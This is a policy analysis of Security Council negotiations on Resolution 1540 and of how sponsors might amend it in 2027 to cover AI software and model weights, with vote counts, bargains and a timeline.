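In November 2022 the Committee's mandate was about to run out. Mexico was both the Committee's chair and the penholder, the member that writes a draft and runs the talks on it. According to Security Council Report, Mexico circulated a first draft on 14 November and held the first round of talks two days later. After three revisions, it put the text under silence procedure on 28 November, under which a text goes forward unless a member objects before a deadline.

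Russia objected to an annex setting out the role of the Group of Experts, and to a paragraph on the full, equal and meaningful participation of women in the Committee's activities. The Council put off the vote from 29 to 30 November. Mexico removed the annex and softened the paragraph on women, but Russia still proposed a rival draft that only renewed the mandate. Mexico then moved the paragraph on women to the preamble, Russia withdrew its draft, and all fifteen members voted for Mexico's text.

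| Text | Group of Experts | Women's participation |
|---|---|---|
| Mexico's fourth draft, 28 November | An annex sets out the experts' roles and responsibilities | A numbered paragraph "urging" the Committee to consider it |
| Mexico's revised draft, 29 November | The Committee must review its own guidelines on the experts by 30 April 2023 | A numbered paragraph "encouraging" the Committee |
| Russia's rival draft | No substantive change | No substantive change |
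| Resolution 2663, 30 November | The Committee must review its guidelines | Preamble only |

None of these proposals would have obliged states to do anything. Russia has regularly argued that the Council should deal only with threats to international peace, since the General Assembly and the Human Rights Council already work on women's rights. It makes a similar argument about AI, so a binding duty on software would probably meet at least as much resistance.

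The deadline helped Russia because the mandate expired on the day of the vote, and members who wanted a better text also wanted the Committee to survive. Russia could offer them a plain renewal, which protected the Committee but gave them nothing else. The rival draft could be useful without nine supporters because it showed Mexico what Russia would accept if the talks failed.

The comprehensive review, which was meant to inform the renewal, went no better. After the Committee considered a first draft of the report, members negotiated intensely for more than two months before agreeing on the final version on 29 November, a day before the vote. Russia sent an official from Moscow, who seems to have been particularly active in trying to weaken the report. Members disagreed about how to refer to new and emerging technologies, about the financing of proliferation, and about closer work with the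 Council's counter-terrorism committees. Security Council Report described the agreed recommendations as "fairly general".

China and India agreed with Russia that the Committee should settle the experts' role internally, and China also joined Russia in opposing major changes to the Committee's mandate. Albania, France, Ireland, Mexico, Norway, the United Kingdom and the United States favoured the annex. But after the vote, several members complained that their proposals had been left out and blamed "one Council member". China shared some of Russia's objections but did not break silence or table a rival text, which suggests that it might abstain on a draft it dislikes.

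In 2022 the Council also moved the request to control intangible transfers of technology from a numbered paragraph to the preamble. This is the more worrying precedent for AI, because the Council weakened wording on software that it had already agreed.

### Russia's objections

All fifteen Council members spoke at the annual meeting on the Committee's work, held on 16 March 2026 (United Nations, *Non-proliferation of weapons of mass destruction*). Russia called it unacceptable to bring "the development of new technologies" into the Committee's work (official record, S/PV.10122).

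Russia's objections partly concern the Committee's powers. In February 2022 it warned against turning the Committee into "an invigilator, controller or judge", and against giving the experts functions that would let them interfere in states' internal affairs. According to Security Council Report, Russia repeated in November 2025 that others were trying to expand the experts' activities beyond their mandate. A draft could meet much of this objection by placing duties on states without giving the experts anything new to inspect.

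In the Council's September 2025 debate, Russia also questioned whether AI, as a broad theme, falls within the Council's mandate, and said that larger and more inclusive forums should discuss it. That argument has some force against a general resolution on AI, but less against a rule about nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, which the Council has regulated since 2004. Russia also welcomed the 2016 resolution's appeal on science and technology.

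### China's conditions

At the March meeting, China wanted states to govern emerging technologies mainly through the UN but opposed the abuse of export controls. Its ambassador, Fu Cong, expanded on both points in an open debate on 24 November 2026. He asked states to protect every country's right to use technology peacefully and to avoid "overstretching the concept of national security", according to Xinhua's *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (2026). The US rule on remote access to advanced chips, which restricts companies headquartered in China, had taken effect five days earlier.

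Sponsors of an amendment could use Fu's remarks in a longer Chinese-language report, Xinhua's *中方强调应妥善使用和治理新兴科技* (2026). He called on states to stop terrorist organisations and extremist forces from using new technology, and to treat safety and human control of AI as a minimum requirement. In September 2025, China had urged the Council to make the misuse of AI by terrorists and criminal networks a priority concern.

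China therefore publicly supports keeping dangerous AI from private groups. It objects to controls that one group of states uses against another. A UN rule that applied equally everywhere and concerned only non-state actors would be consistent with what Fu said. But leading open-weight developers are based in China, and a duty to test models before publication would affect them directly. Nothing in China's statements suggests that it would accept such a duty.

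### The American position

The United States has argued for a stronger 1540 Committee for years. In 2022 it wanted the Committee's experts to work "without having to seek individual approval for each and every action". In November 2025 it complained that one member's opposition had kept the experts from attending regional meetings.

Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House science office, told the Security Council's September 2025 debate that the United States rejected all attempts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. Security Council Report's *Maintaining International Peace and Security in the Age of Rapid Technological Change* (2026) links American reservations about the Council's work on AI to a wider opposition to centralised international approaches.

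These positions are compatible if the text is about proliferation. Resolution 1540 leaves each government to write and enforce its own law, so extending it need not give the UN any control over American companies. The day before Kratsios spoke, President Trump proposed to the General Assembly that an AI system be used to verify the Biological Weapons Convention, so his administration does not object to every link between AI and weapons treaties. It has also raised technology issues in the Council when that suited its interests. On 5 March 2026 it convened a briefing on critical minerals and argued that a highly concentrated market in the materials for AI and robotics could enable political coercion.

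The administration would be more likely to object to the details. A duty to test unpublished models would regulate American developers more than any others, and a UN standard for those tests would look like the centralised control that Kratsios rejected.

### Support for a stronger text

Britain is the permanent member most openly in favour of using the 2027 review. Its statement to the March meeting, *Resolution 1540 remains as important to international security today* (2026), calls the review "our opportunity to develop clear recommendations to strengthen the resolution". Britain also wants help to go to the states that need it most.

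France, Denmark, Greece and Slovenia issued a joint statement on AI on 31 December 2025, urging Council members to work together to anticipate, assess and address emerging risks. France had said in September that the Council's role should complement other UN work. Neither the British nor the French statement commits its government to new binding duties on software.

The most direct proposal came from Morocco, which was not a Council member. In the September 2025 debate, it suggested that members consider an approach similar to resolution 1540 for AI capabilities in the hands of non-state actors and terrorist groups. Morocco belongs to none of the four main supplier arrangements, so it could sponsor a draft without seeming to defend an exclusive group. But its suggestion appears to cover any dangerous AI, so a drafter would have to persuade Morocco to narrow it to weapons of mass destruction.

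Other governments outside the Council are wary. Egypt said in a 2024 debate on cyber threats that members should not use the Council "as a legislative body that attempts to set norms and rules" for everyone else. Brazil has accepted that the Council should respond to incidents involving AI, but warned against treating all of AI as a security matter. Even Switzerland, which wrote the Council's only separate statement on technology, said in the same debate that developing rules of behaviour was the General Assembly's job.

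### What the Council has agreed on technology

The Council adopts presidential statements by consensus, so the Swiss statement of October 2024 shows what members will accept when all of them must agree. Such statements do not bind states the way a Chapter VII decision does. The Swiss statement recognised that scientific advances carry both promise and risks for international peace, and it committed the Council to take those advances into account more systematically.

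Earlier drafts would have encouraged the Secretary-General to include scientific advances in his reports on particular conflicts, and they mentioned expert advice and partnerships with scientists. Members removed these passages, along with a reference to *anticipating* the effects of new science, leaving only a commitment to take those effects into account. Much as in 2022, the final text kept the general language without the practical steps.

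Estonia has already tried to win agreement in the Council on cybersecurity. After the Council held its first open debate on the subject in June 2021, Estonia drafted a statement and showed it to other members one by one. It gave up because members disagreed about how international law applies to cyber operations, and some worried that a statement would interfere with talks in the General Assembly.

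The Council finds it easier to agree on terrorism, but technology has caused disputes there too. On 11 September 2026 members met to mark the 25th anniversary of the attacks on the United States, and planned to adopt their first presidential statement on terrorism in five years. Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026), a report by UN News, describes tense talks over references to specific groups and over language on new technology. Briefers were expected to focus partly on militants' use of AI, drones and encrypted platforms. If members dispute how a non-binding statement should describe that use, a duty to prevent it will be harder to agree on.

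The Council has nevertheless discussed technology more and more often. Speakers in the September 2025 debate called AI a "double-edged sword", according to the United Nations' *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General*. On 2 September 2026, members held an informal dialogue on practical uses of AI. On 29 October, they debated how drones, autonomous vessels and cyberattacks affect shipping, according to Global Issues.

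The meeting of 24 November 2026 dealt with AI and drones in war. Secretary-General António Guterres told members that they had "a special duty" to keep competition over new technology from destabilising international peace, and that killer robots "must have no place in our future". A week earlier in Geneva, about 100 countries had failed to get negotiations on a binding instrument for autonomous weapons, according to Global Issues. Euronews' *Russia stalls UN bid to regulate AI 'killer robots' as deadline looms* (2026) attributes the deadlock to Russia. The deadlock is another reason to leave autonomous weapons out of an amendment, since including them would bring in the same unresolved dispute.

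The Council's informal expert group on technology, peace and security, which had met for the first time on 18 November, was more useful for resolution 1540. Security Council Report had recommended such a group in March, partly because members could set it up without a resolution or full consensus. In that proposal, participation was voluntary and the group would not negotiate outcomes, so Russia could stay away but could not stop the others from meeting. The group could hear from scientists who have tested how much AI models help with biological or chemical weapons. This would give sponsors some of the shared evidence that the Committee may fail to produce.

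*Aware but Unwired*, a paper from New York University's Center on International Cooperation, finds that the permanent members lack the consensus needed to create a new Council body or agenda item on AI. It recommends adapting existing tools instead. Extending resolution 1540 fits that advice reasonably well, because the resolution already has a committee, a group of experts and a Council agenda item. But the paper's proposals mostly concern briefings and better analysis, and a new legal duty would be a much larger adaptation.

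### The Committee before the review

The 1540 Committee, which must carry out the 2027 review, had no chair in March 2026 because Council members were still negotiating who would lead which committee that year. Jennifer Locetta, the deputy US ambassador, acted as chair at the March meeting because the United States held the Council's presidency. Panama's ambassador, Eloy Alfaro de Alba, had chaired the Committee in 2025.

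The Group of Experts had six members and three vacancies, which the Committee was still considering. The Secretary-General had appointed Luiz Carlos de Faria of Brazil as the Group's new coordinator in January. The Committee had no chair, so the United Kingdom, its traditional vice-chair, submitted the annual programme of work.

A missing chair matters more in a review year. In 2022 the chair led the review and drafted the renewal. Without a chair, nobody is clearly responsible for finding a compromise on technology, and a member that prefers delay can get it without doing anything. Members will also have to allocate the chairs again when the Council's membership changes in January 2027. The British statement in March asked them to do this quickly.

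The Committee still held an open briefing in October 2025, where 42 states and nine organisations made statements, and in December it adopted a paper setting out how it would conduct the review. By March 2026, 157 states had named a national contact for the resolution, although Security Council Report notes that the December 2025 training course for contacts in Latin America and the Caribbean was the first since 2016. The informal expert group followed in November, giving members a second place to discuss technology while the Committee prepares its report.

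### Counting votes for 2027

Denmark, Greece, Pakistan, Panama and Somalia leave the Council at the end of 2026. Bahrain, Colombia, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Latvia and Liberia stay for another year. The five incoming members will fill two Western seats and one each for Africa, Asia and the Pacific, and Latin America and the Caribbean. Of the four governments behind the joint statement on AI, only France will still have a seat.

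No government has said how it would vote on an AI amendment. The following vote count is an estimate for a narrow draft that confirms existing duties on listed software and requires states to protect certain unpublished model weights.

| Members in 2027 | Votes | Likely position |
|---|---|---|
| France, the United Kingdom, Latvia and the two new Western members | 5 | Probably in favour |
| Bahrain, Colombia, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Liberia, and the new members from Africa, Asia and the Pacific, and Latin America and the Caribbean | 7 | Open |
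| United States | 1 | Possibly in favour, if the text gives the UN no role in governing AI |
| China | 1 | Possible abstention, in return for guarantees on peaceful use |
| Russia | 1 | Opposed, with some chance of abstention |

The sponsors would need three of the seven open votes if the United States joined the five probable supporters, and four if it abstained. Most of the seven have little or no advanced AI industry, so protecting unpublished weights would require little of them. They would be more concerned about the precedent of the Council making law and about access to foreign models and computing.

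A vote in March 2026 gives some idea of where the continuing members stand. Russia proposed its own draft on the hostilities in the Middle East as an alternative to a text the Council had just adopted. China, Pakistan, Russia and Somalia voted for it, according to Security Council Report's *April 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026). Latvia and the United States voted against, and the other nine members abstained, including Bahrain, Colombia, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Liberia.

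The subject was very different from AI, so the vote is weak evidence of what those four governments think of model weights. But it suggests that Russia could not pass a rival draft in 2027 and would have to rely on its veto for influence, especially as two of its four votes came from members that are leaving the Council.

Broad sponsorship may make a veto less attractive. The resolution the Council adopted in March had 136 co-sponsors, and Russia let it pass although it preferred its own text. But in March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored sanctions on North Korea, even though thirteen members voted for renewal and China only abstained. That veto is a worrying precedent for resolution 1540, because both cases involve experts who report on proliferation.

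### Possible bargains

*China and peaceful use.* Resolution 1540 already states in its preamble that preventing proliferation should not hamper peaceful cooperation. China would probably want a stronger guarantee in a numbered paragraph. But a ban on restricting peaceful trade in AI would prohibit American chip controls, so the United States would likely veto it. Sponsors could write that nothing in the resolution justifies denying another state software or computing for peaceful purposes. The United States could then keep its export rules but could not claim the Council's authority for them.

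China might consider that guarantee inadequate, since it would not get Chinese companies any more chips. The sponsors could add help for developing countries, such as training for licensing officers and access to other states' testing laboratories. Fu asked in November for help in closing the technology gap, and China could present such a provision as a gain for poorer states. The provision would also appeal to several of the seven open members.

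*Russia and the experts.* The sponsors could leave the Group of Experts out of the new paragraphs. States would report on model weights as they do on everything else, and the Committee would get no power to examine companies or tests. The loss would be smaller than it seems, because the experts already rely mainly on what states tell them and cannot act without the Committee's approval. Western members would still dislike the omission because they have spent years trying to loosen those restrictions.

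A sentence confirming that paragraph 3 covers listed software in any form should be the easiest part for Russia to accept, because Russia has already agreed to control listed software as a member of the Missile Technology Control Regime and the Wassenaar Arrangement. States outside these arrangements may find it harder to accept, and the sponsors could reassure them by repeating that each state decides which controls are appropriate.

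Russia may also veto a reasonable text because of its wider quarrel with Western governments, and no drafting concession would prevent that. Its conduct in 2022 is mildly encouraging, since it voted for the resolution once it had what it wanted. But only two paragraphs about the Committee's internal work were at stake then, and accepting a new legal duty would be a much bigger concession.

*The United States and national control.* The text should refer to software, model weights and proliferation, and avoid the phrase "AI governance". Each government would choose its own tests and enforce its own law. The sponsors could discourage easy tests by requiring states to publish their methods, which would expose weak tests without giving the UN authority to reject them.

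A draft sponsored by states from several regions, led by Morocco or a similar state, would have a better chance of winning the undecided votes than a Western draft. The sponsors could involve the wider UN membership by holding an open debate while the text can still change, and by taking some of the draft's language from the General Assembly.

The UN's work on small arms is a precedent for involving both the Council and the General Assembly. The Council first debated small arms as a separate subject in 1999. In 2001 a conference convened by the General Assembly agreed on a programme of action, which became the main framework for national rules. The Council built controls on small arms into its embargoes and peacekeeping missions, but did not adopt a general resolution on them until 2013, fourteen years after its first debate. AI developers will release many generations of models in that much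 time, so sponsors could copy this division of labour but would have to move much faster.

### Concessions the sponsors should refuse

Moving to the preamble weakens some paragraphs more than others. The paragraph on women's participation was always advice, so it kept some of its political purpose there. But a duty to protect model weights would lose all its binding force, and sponsors who agreed to move it would have spent their effort on a provision that no state has to carry out.

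Requesting controls on listed software can be worse than saying nothing about them, because a government could cite a paragraph that merely "encourages" them as evidence that they are optional, as it could with the 2016 text. The sponsors should withdraw the sentence on listed software if they cannot get the Council to word it as confirmation of an existing duty.

The sponsors have more room to compromise on the other terms. They could accept a time limit, a narrower category of models, a longer period to pass national laws or no new task for the Committee, and any of these would leave a real obligation in place. It would make sense to offer these concessions before changing the verb "decides", and to agree among themselves on that order before Russia or anyone else breaks silence.

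### The calendar to 2032

| Date | Event | What sponsors could do |
|---|---|---|
| January 2027 | Five new members take their seats, and the Committee's annual programme of work is due | Brief the new members and press for a chair |
| By the end of March 2027 | The chair briefs the Council | Ask for listed software and intangible transfers to feature in the review |
| Around May 2027, if the Committee follows the 2022 timetable | Open consultations on the review | Bring in states outside the Council, including possible co-sponsors |
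| By early September 2027 | Latest sensible date for a first draft of the review report | Allow at least the two months that members needed in 2022 |
| Before December 2027 | The Committee must complete the review | Secure a factual finding on software, even without a recommendation |
| 31 December 2027 | Bahrain, Colombia, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Latvia and Liberia leave the Council | Hold the vote before this date, or start again with their successors |
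| By 30 November 2032 | A second review, then renewal or expiry of the mandate | Examine how any new duties have worked |

The open consultations are the best chance to hear from governments that would have to carry out the new duties. Regional organisations could help them prepare. In February 2026 the Organization of American States brought together bodies that help Latin American and Caribbean countries implement the resolution. UNODA reports that participants wanted frank discussion of the obstacles and less duplication of effort. A regional group that had agreed on what its members could manage would be a useful ally in negotiations in New York.

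The sponsors should keep their draft resolution separate from the review report. If they tabled it while the Committee was still negotiating the report, Russia could refuse to approve the report until they withdrew the draft. But if the Committee finishes only at the end of November, the sponsors would have one month before five members leave the Council. A report agreed by September would give them three months, which is a good reason to seek an early first draft of the report and to accept modest recommendations if that speeds up agreement.

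The sponsors would also have an advantage that Mexico lacked. The Committee's mandate does not expire in 2027, so Russia could not offer a plain renewal on the condition that they drop all their other proposals. If the talks failed, the Committee would carry on as before, and the sponsors could try again in 2028 with a different Council membership.

Waiting for the 2032 renewal would put members under the same deadline pressure as in 2022. They would need a text by 30 November, and a government opposed to new duties could again offer only to extend the mandate. Before then, developers could also publish many models that a rule adopted in 2027 might have covered.
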